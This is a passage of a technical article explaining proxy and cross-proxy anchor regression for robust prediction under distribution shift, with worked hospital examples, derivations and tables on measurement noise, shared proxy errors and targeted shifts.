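An analyst might assume a value of ρ. Oberst and colleagues simulate this with three shift variables, three measurements and one hidden variable. Their proxy is equally reliable in every direction, and its true reliability ρ ranges from 0.05 to 1. The analyst uses λ = 5 and always assumes ρ = 0.4, so takes the minimised loss to be the worst-case error over second moments up to 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 times those in training. For each true value of ρ, the simulation draws 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations and compares the analyst's estimate with the actual worst-case error over that range.

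The paper contradicts itself about what happens when the true ρ is below 0.4. The main text describes the estimate as too conservative, while the appendix describes it as too low, so that the analyst underestimates the danger. The appendix must be right. By Theorem 1, the minimised loss is the worst case over second moments up to 1 + 5ρ, and when ρ is below 0.4, this range is smaller than the analyst believes.

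The first worked example confirms the direction and indicates the sizes. With a true ρ of 0.1, the minimised loss is 1.60 but the error at a second moment of 3 is 1.84, so the loss is 0.24 too low. With a true ρ of 1, the minimised loss is 1.86 and the error is 1.80, so the loss is 0.06 too high. Assuming too high a reliability therefore leaves the hospital with a larger error than the minimised loss indicates, and in this example it also produces the larger discrepancy.

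### Outside information about the noise

The most direct remedy is a validation sample, a group of patients for whom the hospital records A accurately. The squared correlation between W and A in that sample estimates ρ. For Gaussian data with a true ρ of 0.5, a sample of 200 patients gives a standard error of about 0.05. The 95 per cent interval is then roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the λ needed to match an intended weight of 5 lies between 8.3 and 12.5.

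Repeat measurements are cheaper, since they do not require an accurate record of A. If some patients report their income twice and their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two reports is ρ. Errors that persist spoil this estimate. Suppose true income has variance 1, each patient's habitual misstatement has variance 0.5, and fresh error at each report has variance 0.5. The two reports correlate at 0.75 although ρ is 0.5, and the mistake is in the dangerous direction. (If every patient reports twice, the second report can serve as another proxy and cancel the noise without an estimate of ρ.)

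*Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) allows for errors that persist across repeated records of the same units, but the researcher must assume a limit on that persistence. If the readings are more persistent than the limit, they must contain some real signal. In the simplest case, if successive readings correlate at 0.6 and their errors at no more than 0.2, then ρ, the share of the readings' variance that comes from the signal, is at least (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If the researcher allows the error to be as persistent as the signal, this lower bound falls to zero.

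Published reliability ratios are a third option, and labour economists have collected many. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) cautions that reliability can be below 0.65, and that the lower published values may suit wages better after adjustment for other variables. This is because ρ depends on the population as well as the questionnaire. If true income has variance 4 in a national survey and the error has variance 1, ρ is 0.8. Incomes may vary less among a hospital's patients. If their true income has variance 1 and the error variance is unchanged, ρ is 0.5. Borrowing the error variance is safer, and dividing it by the variance of W in the hospital's own data gives 1 − ρ.

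Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026) prove in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* that a single proxy identifies the causal effect of X on Y if the analyst knows how the noise arises and the proxy retains enough information about the hidden variable. In the linear Gaussian case, knowing the noise variance is enough. In the covariance example, knowing that the noise variance is 8.1 would fix ρ at 0.1, and therefore α at 0.10 and the robust coefficient at 0.97.

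Sometimes the noise variance is public. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the US Census Bureau adds noise with a known distribution to its data to protect respondents' privacy. In other cases, researchers can estimate it with an experiment. Vollmer and colleagues tested their method on a computer-controlled optical device with lights, polarisers and sensors. In a separate run, they set the hidden variable to zero, so any remaining variation in the proxy was noise.

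With a noisy proxy, the version that used this calibration did nearly as well as adjusting for the hidden variable itself. A version that estimated the noise while fitting the model had a larger error. Vollmer and colleagues have no guarantee for that version, but it did reasonably well in their simulations. It came out ahead in one with exponential distributions and 5,000 observations, which is consistent with the finding that non-Gaussian data carry extra information about the noise.

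### Reporting results over a range of ρ

When outside information gives only a range for ρ, the analyst can report the worst-case error across that range. For a single shift variable and any fixed b, it equals

E[R(b)²] + (λ/ρ)·E[(best linear prediction of R(b) from W)²]

Here λ is the weight for the protection the analyst intends, even if b was computed with a different weight. Everything except ρ comes from the training data. The table applies the formula to the covariance example, again for second moments of A up to 6.

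| Weight used in fitting | b | Error in training | Worst case if ρ = 1 | Worst case if ρ = 0.2 | Worst case if ρ = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 8.08 | 9.45 | 14.93 | 34.97 |
| 43 | 0.91 | 11.01 | 11.66 | 14.30 | 23.94 |
| 98 | 1.25 | 15.49 | 15.81 | 17.07 | 21.70 |

A weight of 98 minimises the worst case over every ρ that fits the data. A weight of 43 keeps the worst-case error within about 2.2 of the lowest achievable, whatever ρ is, so it is a reasonable compromise for a hospital with no outside information.

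*Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) applies a similar approach to the slope of a regression with a noisy predictor. The analyst states a limit on the mean squared measurement error and reports every slope compatible with it. Unlike in the proxy model, the errors may depend on the outcome.

Often the analyst does not need a precise value of ρ. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) points out, for a different regression problem, that correcting an estimate requires a point estimate of the reliability, while checking whether the uncorrected result is good enough requires only a lower bound. The same check works here. The coefficient 0.43 has a worst-case error of 8.08 + 1.37/ρ, so a clinic that can tolerate an error of 12 can use it if ρ is at least 0.35. The training data give a lower bound of only 0.051, but a small validation sample could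 establish that ρ is high enough.

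## What does a second proxy restore?

If the hospital has two proxies with unrelated errors, it can recover the full guarantee of anchor regression without an accurate record of A or an estimate of ρ. Suppose every patient reports their income on admission (W) and again at a follow-up visit (Z). If the mistakes in the two reports are unrelated, the covariance of W and Z comes only from true income. Oberst and colleagues base a penalty on this covariance and call the method cross-proxy anchor regression.

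### The cross-proxy penalty

Each proxy has its own equation:

W = β_Wᵀ·A + ε_W

Z = β_Zᵀ·A + ε_Z

The noise terms ε_W and ε_Z have mean zero and are independent of each other, of A, and of the noise ε in X, Y and H. W and Z each have as many components as A, and the matrices β_W and β_Z are invertible, so each proxy carries information about every component of A. The two proxies may have different units and different amounts of noise.

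With one proxy, the penalty is E[R·Wᵀ]·E[W·Wᵀ]⁻¹·E[W·R], where R is the residual R(b). The noise in W enters only through the middle term, because that is the only place where W multiplies itself. The cross-proxy loss puts Z in place of one W:

loss_WZ(b) = E[R²] + λ·E[R·Wᵀ]·E[Z·Wᵀ]⁻¹·E[Z·R]

As before, the residual is R = wᵀε + cᵀA, where c holds its sensitivity to each component of A. The noise in the proxies is uncorrelated with everything in R, so

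E[R·Wᵀ] = cᵀ·E[AAᵀ]·β_W

E[Z·R] = β_Zᵀ·E[AAᵀ]·c

The middle term would also contain E[ε_Z·ε_Wᵀ], but this is zero because the two errors are independent:

E[Z·Wᵀ] = β_Zᵀ·E[AAᵀ]·β_W

Its inverse is β_W⁻¹·E[AAᵀ]⁻¹·(β_Zᵀ)⁻¹. In the full product, β_W, β_Zᵀ and one E[AAᵀ] cancel against their inverses, which leaves cᵀ·E[AAᵀ]·c, exactly the penalty for a recorded A.

It follows that, for every b, the cross-proxy loss equals the largest mean squared error under any intervention ν with E[ννᵀ] ⪯ (1 + λ)·E[AAᵀ], which is Theorem 2 of Oberst and colleagues. The proof uses only covariances, so the errors must be uncorrelated but need not be independent, as in Londschien's version of the theorem for a recorded A. The amount by which a patient misstates their income may therefore depend on their true income.

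### The estimator

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the coefficients in closed form:

b = (E[XXᵀ] + λQ)⁻¹·(E[XY] + λq)

where Q = E[XWᵀ]·E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹·E[ZXᵀ] and q = E[XWᵀ]·E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹·E[ZY]. Swapping W and Z changes neither Q nor q in the population. In a sample the two versions differ a little, and the minimiser of the sample loss uses their average.

With a single shift variable and a single measurement, the formula becomes

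b = (E[XY]·E[WZ] + λ·E[XW]·E[ZY]) / (E[X²]·E[WZ] + λ·E[XW]·E[XZ])

In the earlier covariance example, X, Y and W had variance 9, and every ρ from 0.06 to 1 fitted the data. Suppose Z is a repeat measurement of W, with the same weight on A and independent noise. The covariance of W and Z is then 9ρ, which the hospital can measure. If the covariance is 9, then ρ is 1, the proxy is perfect, and the formula gives 0.43 at λ = 5. If it is 0.9, then ρ is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.97. In each case, the hospital would have found the same coefficient by recording A.

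### Relation to instrumental variables

Economists have long used a second measurement to correct regression dilution. Using Z as an instrument for W replaces the diluted slope of R on W with E[R·Z]/E[W·Z], and neither expectation depends on the noise in W or Z. For one shift variable, the cross-proxy penalty is this corrected slope multiplied by E[R·W].

Noise in Z does not bias the estimate, as was also true of noise in the surrogate instrument described earlier. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) shows that, for binary variables, error in the instrument leaves the estimated effect unbiased as long as the error depends only on the instrument's true value, while error in the treatment biases the estimate away from zero.

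An analyst could instead use the two reports to estimate ρ and then correct λ. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) compares the equivalent strategies in ordinary regression. For two standardised, equally noisy measurements, dividing the estimated slope by their correlation gives the same result as using one measurement as an instrument for the other. Likewise, dividing λ by the correlation of W and Z gives the one-proxy method the same loss as the cross-proxy method. But this correction requires the two reports to be equally reliable, while the cross-proxy penalty does not.

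### Relation to proxy methods for hidden confounding

Another literature uses two proxies to estimate the causal effect of X on Y when an unrecorded variable influences both. *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) derives conditions under which the effect can be recovered from proxies of the hidden variable. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) proves that two suitable proxies can be enough to identify the effect even when the data do not determine how noisy the proxies are.

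When the variables are linear and Gaussian, the calculation of Miao and colleagues takes two regressions. One regresses Y on X and Z, with coefficients y_X and y_Z. The other regresses W on X and Z, with coefficients w_X and w_Z. The causal effect is

y_X − y_Z·w_X/w_Z

In the first worked example, X = A + ε_X and Y = A + ε_Y. If both proxies equal A plus noise of variance 1, all four coefficients are 1/3 and the formula gives zero, the true effect of X on Y. Adjusting for Z alone would leave a coefficient of 1/3 on X.

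Multiplying out the two regressions turns this formula into the cross-proxy formula with λ = −1. Anchor regression at that weight adjusts for A completely, so the estimators from the two literatures coincide at one end of the same family. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) states the linear result for a single hidden confounder and notes that neither proxy is valid by itself, because the conditions on each involve the other.

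Estimating the causal effect requires weaker assumptions about the proxies than robust prediction does. Miao and colleagues allow Z to be related to X, and W to Y, beyond what the hidden variable explains, while Theorem 2 rules out both of these relationships.

*A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) observes that the causal effect depends on the joint distribution of Y, Z and X and on that of W, Z and X, but not on the joint distribution of Y and W. The two distributions can therefore be estimated from separate datasets, and in the linear case summary statistics are enough. The single-measurement formula above has the same property at every λ, since it contains no E[WY]. A hospital could collect W from patients whose outcomes it does not know yet, provided that they come from the same population as the patients whose outcomes it does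 know.

### Proxies that measure different parts of A

Two proxies are not enough if each measures a different factor. Suppose income reflects only housing stability and distance to the nearest clinic reflects only access to care. Oberst and colleagues treat such a pair as one larger proxy with two components, so Theorem 1 applies and the noise in both components still weakens the protection. To cancel the noise, the hospital would need two readings of each factor, such as two income reports and two independent measures of distance.

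An analyst who used the cross-proxy penalty on this pair anyway might not notice the mistake. The penalty is undefined if the two factors are uncorrelated, because E[WZ] is then zero, but at a correlation of 0.1 the formula returns a number that can be badly wrong. For example, suppose both factors have variance 1, and a coefficient vector gives a residual that rises by 1 per unit of the first factor and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The penalty with A recorded is 1.8. The cross-proxy penalty is 0.9 × (−0.9)/0.1, or −8.1, so the method would favour a predictor that it should penalise.

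Having more proxy components than hidden factors causes a milder problem. If income and distance both reflect a single factor and the hospital has two readings of each, the matrix E[ZWᵀ] has rank one, so it cannot be inverted. Adding income and distance together within each reading solves this.

### Errors that the proxies share

Independence of the errors is the hardest condition to defend, because the same patient answers both income questions. The consequences below are derived here from the penalty and are not results from Oberst and colleagues.

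Let A have variance 1, let W and Z each equal A plus noise, and let the two noise terms have covariance κ. E[WZ] is then 1 + κ instead of 1, which divides the penalty by 1 + κ. The method guards against second moments up to

1 + λ/(1 + κ)

The table gives the results for the first worked example with λ = 5 and noise of variance 1 in each proxy.

| Error covariance κ | Bound | b | Minimised loss | Error if s = 6 | Error if s = 20 |
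|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 2.36 |
| 1 (the same report twice) | 3.5 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 2.59 |

In the last row Z is a copy of W, so it adds nothing and the bound is the same as for a single proxy with ρ = 0.5. With a positive κ, the minimised loss understates the error at s = 6, as it does with one proxy. A negative κ gives too much protection, and the bound grows without limit as κ approaches −1. Errors could be negatively related if, for example, patients who leave a benefit out of one answer count it twice in the other.

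A poor second proxy can reduce the protection. Suppose the noise in W has variance 0.1, the noise in Z has variance 4, and their covariance κ is 0.6. Adding Z to W then lowers the bound from 5.5 to 4.1. In general, adding Z weakens the guarantee whenever κ exceeds the noise variance of W.

*Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024), which also uses repeated noisy measurements, gives a nutrition research example of shared error. The errors in 24-hour dietary recalls correlate with those in food-frequency questionnaires, so the two are not independent measurements of a person's diet. Errors may correlate within one measurement, as when a monitor misreads several pollutants together. The cross-proxy penalty also works in this case, because only covariances between W and Z enter its middle term.

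That paper's conditions also rule out errors that are related to the true value. Such errors appear in validation studies of earnings surveys, where high earners tend to understate their pay and low earners tend to overstate it. Cross-proxy anchor regression can handle these errors when they are linear in the true value. If people report 0.8 of their true deviation from the average, β_W is 0.8, and it cancels.

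Software can easily produce two proxies, but their errors may not be independent. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) uses machine-generated measures as instruments for each other. It describes independent errors as a more defensible assumption when the measures come from different models, and warns that two measures from the same pretrained model can share errors.

### Proxies related to the outcome

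In the earlier example, illness lowers reported income, so W = A + 0.3·ε_Y plus independent noise. If Z stays clean, the cross-proxy penalty is (1.3 − b)·(1 − b), and b approaches 1.15 as λ grows, instead of the invariant value 1. With W alone, b would approach 1.3, so adding the clean proxy halves the bias. The penalty is negative for every b between 1 and 1.3, so the minimised loss falls below zero when λ is large enough, although a mean squared error cannot be negative.

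The four recorded variables provide a check on this. With one shift variable, the small Gaussian model from earlier now has nine parameters and ten moments, so one equation is left over:

E[XW]·E[ZY] = E[XZ]·E[WY]

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.3, so with enough data the hospital would detect that something is wrong, but not which proxy is contaminated. An analyst who knows that it is W can use the single-measurement formula as written, without averaging it with the version that swaps W and Z. The formula never pairs W with Y, so it returns the correct 6/7 at λ = 5. This works only if Y has no effect on X, because otherwise ε_Y would also appear in X.

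If illness affects both reports equally, both sides of the equation are 1.3, so the check passes even though b again approaches 1.3. The check also can't detect errors shared only by W and Z, because it doesn't include E[WZ].

More proxies may help. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a causal effect from many proxies when some are invalid. Because this result concerns a causal effect, it does not by itself guarantee a predictor's worst-case performance.

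### Small samples

The one-proxy penalty is a square, so it cannot be negative. The cross-proxy penalty divides by the sample covariance of W and Z, which can be close to zero or have the wrong sign even when every assumption holds. The calculations here are again derivations that assume one Gaussian shift variable, A, with variance 1 and two equally reliable proxies, W and Z, each equal to A plus noise.

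The true covariance of W and Z is 1, and the standard error of its estimate from n patients is √((1 + 1/ρ²)/n). With 150 patients and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, and a negative estimate is almost impossible. If ρ falls to 0.05, the standard error rises to 1.63, and the estimate is negative in roughly 27 per cent of samples. Increasing the number of patients to 500 at this lower ρ reduces that share to about 13 per cent.

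A negative sample covariance of W and Z turns the penalty into a reward. In the first worked example with λ = 5, if the other sample moments equal their true values and this covariance is between −2.5 and 0, the loss has no minimum and the closed-form formula returns its maximum. At −2.4, the formula gives b = 13. A positive sample covariance near zero does much less harm because it only acts like a larger λ. At 0.1, for example, b is 0.98.

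Away from these extremes, using two proxies usually reduces expected error despite the extra variance. With ρ = 0.1 and 500 patients, the standard error of b is about 0.10 with two proxies and 0.05 with one, by a first-order approximation. But at a second moment of 6, the expected squared error is about 1.93 with two proxies and 2.34 with one. The approximation ignores the 1 or 2 per cent of samples in which the covariance of W and Z is negative. An analyst can guard against these by using a single proxy unless the covariance is several standard errors above zero.

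A related method, the instrumental-variable correction for measurement error, has a similar weakness. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, note that it is consistent (it converges to the right answer as the sample grows) but biased in finite samples. They argue that ignoring the measurement error is sometimes acceptable.

A weak proxy can also fail to correct bias without any obvious sign. *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026) reports a simulation in which the true value was 0.959. With a weak proxy, a two-proxy method gave a median estimate of 0.977 at every sample size from 10,000 to a million. A simpler method that adjusted only for the other proxy gave a median of 0.976, so adding the weak one did not reduce the bias. According to the paper, such estimates can look precise while being biased, and they become less stable as the sample grows.

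### Simulations with one proxy, two proxies and a recorded A

Oberst and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated model with three shift variables, which they also used to study wrong guesses of ρ. They added a second proxy as reliable as the first and varied their shared reliability from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each reliability, they drew 5,000 training sets of 150 observations and another 5,000 of 500, fitted both proxy methods with λ = 5, and tested each predictor on a new sample of the same size with A fixed at (−2.83, 0.35, 0.71). (The appendix's summary gives 100,000 repetitions instead.) They also calculated the exact losses of least squares and of anchor regression with A recorded. The code is public in clinicalml's *proxy-anchor-regression* repository.

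The squared length of that fixed value is about 8.6, but the guarantee at λ = 5 covers fixed shifts only up to 6, so the shift tested in the experiment is somewhat too large for the guarantee to apply.

The plots show the median error with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Oberst and colleagues chose the median because outliers dominate the mean at low reliability, especially for the two-proxy method with 150 observations. The calculation above predicts this instability. The median shows the typical result but hides the risk of a very bad fit, which matters to a hospital that will train its predictor only once.

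A further experiment used 10 million observations to remove sampling error. It varied the proxies' reliability and tested each predictor under increasingly strong shifts. As reliability rose, the loss of the one-proxy method approached that of anchor regression with A recorded. Theorem 2 implies that, with a sample this large, the two-proxy method should match anchor regression with A recorded at any reliability well above zero.

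Uneven noise can also change which variables a model relies on. Oberst and colleagues simulated causal predictors, which influence Y, and anti-causal predictors, which Y influences. One group of shift variables acted on the causal predictors and another on the anti-causal ones. Both proxies measured the first group with a reliability of 0.5 and the second with a reliability of only 0.1. Over 10,000 datasets of 100,000 observations each, the one-proxy method gave more weight to the anti-causal predictors because it penalised shifts in the second group too lightly, which made those predictors look more stable than they were. The two-proxy method corrected for this and put more weight on the causal predictors.

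A smaller version, worked out by hand, shows the size of the effect. Let X₁ = A₁ + ε₁, Y = X₁ + ε_Y and X₂ = A₂ + Y + ε₂. All variances equal 1, the two reliabilities are unchanged, and λ = 5.

| Method | Coefficient on X₁ (causal) | Coefficient on X₂ (anti-causal) | Error in training | Error if A₂ has second moment 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.222 |
| One proxy | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.673 | 1.082 |
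| Two proxies, or A recorded | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.797 | 0.875 |

With one proxy, the coefficients move less than a quarter of the way from their least-squares values to the values they would have if A were recorded. Adding the second proxy moves them the rest of the way and raises the training error from 0.673 to 0.797.

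## How can partial knowledge of the coming shift be used?

The guarantee that two proxies restore covers rises and falls in A equally, because the robustness set is symmetric around the training mean. But the hospital may know which direction A will shift. If its model is going to a clinic in a poorer district, incomes there will be lower, and local statistics may show by how much. Oberst and colleagues developed targeted anchor regression to use this kind of knowledge. The analyst specifies the mean and covariance that A will have in deployment, and the method minimises the expected error under that shift.

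### The targeted loss

Let μ be the expected mean of A in deployment, measured from its training mean of zero, and let Σ be its expected covariance. The predictor now needs an intercept b₀, so it predicts b₀ + bᵀX. As before, R(b) = wᵀε + cᵀA is the residual without an intercept, and c is its sensitivity to A. Proposition 2 of Oberst and colleagues gives the mean squared error in the new population:

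loss(b, b₀) = E[R(b)²] + cᵀ(Σ − E[AAᵀ])c + (cᵀμ − b₀)²

The first term is the squared error in training. The second replaces the training covariance of A with the expected one. The third is the square of the average error that remains after the intercept, since the shift moves the average residual from zero to cᵀμ. Regressing R(b) on A gives c, so the analyst needs to supply only μ and Σ. The best intercept is b₀ = cᵀμ, which removes the third term, and b then minimises the other two. Setting μ = 0 and Σ = (1 + λ)E[AAᵀ] recovers ordinary anchor regression.

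In the first worked example, X = A + ε_X and Y = A + ε_Y, with all variances equal to 1. Suppose the mean of A moves to 2 and its variance stays at 1. The second term is then zero, so b stays at its least-squares value of 0.5. The average residual becomes (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, so the right intercept is 1. With this intercept the error is 1.50, the same as in training. Without it the error would be 2.50.

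We can also tune ordinary anchor regression for this shift, which has a second moment of 5, by setting λ = 4. This gives b = 5/6 and an error of 1.83. Raising b brings more of the noise in X into the prediction, whereas an intercept adds no noise.

If everyone at the clinic has the same known value of A, then Σ is zero and partialling out A (λ = −1) gives the best b. In the worked example, that b had an error of 7.00 at a second moment of 6. If the second moment is 6 because everyone has A = 2.45, adding an intercept of 2.45 lowers the error to 1.00, the lowest possible.

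A target can also set a different amount of protection for each factor, whereas λ scales the protection for all of them together. Suppose again that the factors are smoking and access to care, uncorrelated and with training variances of 1 and 0.1. Each now has its own measurement, X₁ = A₁ + ε₁ and X₂ = A₂ + ε₂, and the outcome is Y = A₁ + A₂ + ε_Y, with all noise variances equal to 1. At the clinic, both factors have variance 1. Ordinary anchor regression needs λ = 9 to cover the change in access, but this also prepares for a tenfold rise in the variance of smoking, which does not change. Its error at the clinic is 2.33, no better than least squares. Targeted anchor regression prepares only for the change in access and has an error of 2.00.

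The sensitivity to access is harder to estimate, however, because access varied little in the hospital's data. The standard error is about three times what it would be if access had a variance of 1. If a factor did not vary at all in training, the data contain no information about its effect. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) makes the general point that training data determine the worst-case loss only when the deployment shift adds no directions that were absent from training.

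### The target as the centre of an ellipsoid

An analyst may be unsure of μ. Proposition 3 of Oberst and colleagues shows that the same b and b₀ also minimise the worst-case error over every intervention ν with

E[(ν − μ)(ν − μ)ᵀ] ⪯ Σ

For fixed values of ν, this set is an ellipsoid centred on μ, and Σ sets its size and shape.

The two objectives generally have different values. With any intercept, the expected error under the stated shift is

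E[(wᵀε)²] + cᵀΣc + (cᵀμ − b₀)²

while the worst case over the ellipsoid is

E[(wᵀε)²] + (√(cᵀΣc) + |cᵀμ − b₀|)²

The worst case is larger because A shifts further in the direction that increases the intercept's error. In the worked example with b = 0.5 and no intercept, the expected error is 2.50 and the worst case is 3.50, reached when everyone has A = 3. But for every b, the expected and worst-case errors are both smallest at b₀ = cᵀμ, where the extra cross term vanishes and they are equal. They therefore have the same minimiser and the same minimum value.

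This second reading lets the analyst put uncertainty about the mean into Σ. Suppose the variance of A at the clinic will be 1 and its mean will be 2, give or take 1. The second moment around 2 is then at most 1 + 1² = 2. Setting Σ = 2 gives b = 2/3 and b₀ = 2/3, with an error of 1.56 if the mean is exactly 2 and 1.67 if it is 1 or 3. Setting Σ = 1 gives errors of 1.50 and 1.75 in the same two cases.

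### With one proxy, the correction is too small

If the hospital has only a proxy W, the analyst can use W in place of A throughout and specify the mean and covariance W will have in deployment. Noise in W flattens the slope of the residual on W, which makes the correction smaller. Oberst and colleagues show that in the one-variable case, when only the mean shifts, the resulting intercept is ρ times the correct intercept.

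In the example, let W be A plus noise of variance 1, so ρ = 0.5. The mean of W moves to 2 along with the mean of A, but the slope of the residual on W is 0.25 instead of 0.5, which gives an intercept of 0.5 and an error of 1.75. In general, a share (1 − ρ)² of the avoidable error remains, so a proxy with ρ = 0.5 removes three quarters of it and a proxy with ρ = 0.1 removes only about a fifth.

The correction for a change in variance is weakened more, because it contains the diluted slope twice and is therefore multiplied by ρ². Suppose that the mean of A stays at zero and its variance rises to 6. The variance of W then rises from 2 to 7, and an analyst who specifies this rise correctly is protected up to a second moment of 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25. Proxy anchor regression with λ = 5 protects up to 3.5, because it allows for a sixfold rise in the whole variance of W, including the noise. At the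 clinic, the error is 2.05 with the specified target and 1.90 with proxy anchor regression. When only the variance changes, using an accurate target for one noisy proxy can therefore give a larger error than using no target.

### Two proxies recover the targeted loss

A second proxy removes the dilution, as it did for the cross-proxy penalty. The analyst estimates the slope of the residual on W with Z as an instrument:

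d = E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹·E[Z·R(b)]

Under the assumptions of the cross-proxy method, d equals β_W⁻¹c, where β_W holds the weights of A in W. Let μ_W and Σ_W be the mean and covariance of W in deployment. The loss is then

E[R(b)²] + dᵀ(Σ_W − E[WWᵀ])d + (dᵀμ_W − b₀)²

The mean of W in deployment is β_Wᵀμ, so dᵀμ_W = cᵀμ. In the second term, the noise covariance of W appears in both Σ_W and E[WWᵀ] and cancels, which leaves cᵀ(Σ − E[AAᵀ])c. The result is the targeted loss for a recorded A (Theorem 3 of Oberst and colleagues).

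The hospital needs Z only in training and doesn't have to predict how it will change. Suppose W is reported income, Z is distance to the nearest clinic, and both reflect the same single factor. Then a forecast of reported income is enough.

The forecast must be for W itself, on the scale W is measured. Suppose W is reported income, and patients report 0.8 of their true deviation from average income. The analyst learns from tax records that the true deviation at the clinic averages 2, so the reported deviation there will average 1.6. If the analyst enters 2 instead of 1.6, the intercept will be 1.25 instead of 1, which adds 0.06 to the error.

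Weak proxies still make the estimate imprecise. With 500 patients and ρ = 0.1 for both proxies, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.53 by a first-order approximation, which adds 0.28 to the expected error. The total is about 1.78, well below the 2.31 of the one-proxy version.

### What a wrong target costs

Oberst and colleagues compared targeted anchor regression with ordinary anchor regression and least squares in a simulation, testing the predictors both with and without the anticipated shift. They present the results as histograms of the error. The targeted estimator does best when the shift occurs, and it gives up accuracy when it does not. Theory predicts both results in large samples, since least squares has the lowest training error by construction. The sizes depend on the model, and the worked example gives an idea of them:

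| Method | b | b₀ | Error if nothing shifts | Error if the mean moves to 2 | Error if the mean moves to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 4 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Targeted at 2, two proxies | 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| Targeted at 2, one proxy with ρ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 |

Getting the direction of the shift wrong does far more harm than getting its size wrong. The targeted predictor beats least squares whenever the mean moves in the stated direction by more than half the stated amount, and it beats anchor regression with λ = 4 whenever the new mean lies between 1 and 3.5. An analyst who is confident about the direction but unsure of the size should therefore usually state a target on the low side, while one who can't tell the direction is better off with the symmetric set.

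### Where a target can come from

The clinic's own records are one source. If it has outcomes for 25 patients, their average residual under least squares estimates the intercept directly and adds about 0.06 to the expected error, with no proxy and no forecast. If it has measurements but no outcomes yet, the average of X can take the place of a forecast for W. With one shift variable and one measurement, the algebra behind Theorem 3 still works with X in the role of W, and W in the role of Z:

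b₀ = (average of X at the clinic) × E[W·R(b)]/E[XW]

In the example, this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct intercept, using a single proxy of any reliability. It requires that A influence X and that the noise in W be uncorrelated with the noise in X and Y.

Before a clinic has any records, information about its target distribution has to come from people who know the setting. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) offers a way to examine their judgements. The analyst describes how a recorded variable might change, sets limits on the change, and searches within those limits for the distribution that raises a fixed model's loss the most. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. With no limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient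 and no sick ones, which is absurd. Someone who knows how doctors order tests can set more realistic limits.

This method works with nonlinear models and any loss function, but it only evaluates a predictor and does not refit it. It requires the variables that shift to be recorded, and it relies on a quadratic approximation that is accurate for small shifts. Targeted anchor regression needs no approximation because, in the linear model, squared error is exactly quadratic in the shift.

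Rare events in the training data can also be used to reshape the robustness set, without any forecast. The usual anchor penalty averages the squared mean residuals over all environments, and Londschien instead averages them over the worst-affected fraction. In one example, 90 per cent of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10 per cent have shifts of size 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression covers the rare shifts only at λ = 9 or more, which expands the set in both directions. Londschien's version, applied to the worst 10 per cent, covers them without raising the weight above its least-squares value. But the set is still symmetric about zero, so the method has no way to include the knowledge that incomes at the clinic will be lower rather than higher.

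### When the noise in the proxy changes too

The cancellation in Theorem 3 requires the noise in W to have the same covariance in deployment as in training. An analyst can easily violate this condition by taking the clinic's figures from a different survey. Ordinary cross-proxy anchor regression doesn't need the condition, because it uses no information about W in deployment.

Clinical researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which predictors are measured differently across settings. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) describes such differences as common, for example when hospitals follow different protocols or buy tests from different manufacturers. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, adds that the size and distribution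 of measurement error may also vary between settings. Incomes, questionnaires and assays have the same inconsistencies when they are used as proxies.

In the worked example, let the noise in W have variance 1 in training, let the mean of A move to 2 and let its variance stay at 1. The analyst has two proxies and knows the clinic's mean and variance of W exactly, but wrongly assumes that the noise is unchanged:

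| Noise variance of W at the clinic | Variance of A that the analyst infers | b | b₀ | Calculated loss | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Better measurement at the clinic does more harm here than worse measurement. The analyst attributes the reduction in noise to a more uniform population, and so relies too little on X and underestimates the error. If the noise variance falls from 4 to 1, the inferred variance of A is −2 and the loss has no minimum. Noisier measurement only makes the predictor more conservative than necessary.

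A change in the average error of W affects the intercept, b₀, instead. If everyone reports 0.5 more on the clinic's questionnaire than they would on the hospital's, b₀ rises by 0.25 and the prediction error rises by 0.06.

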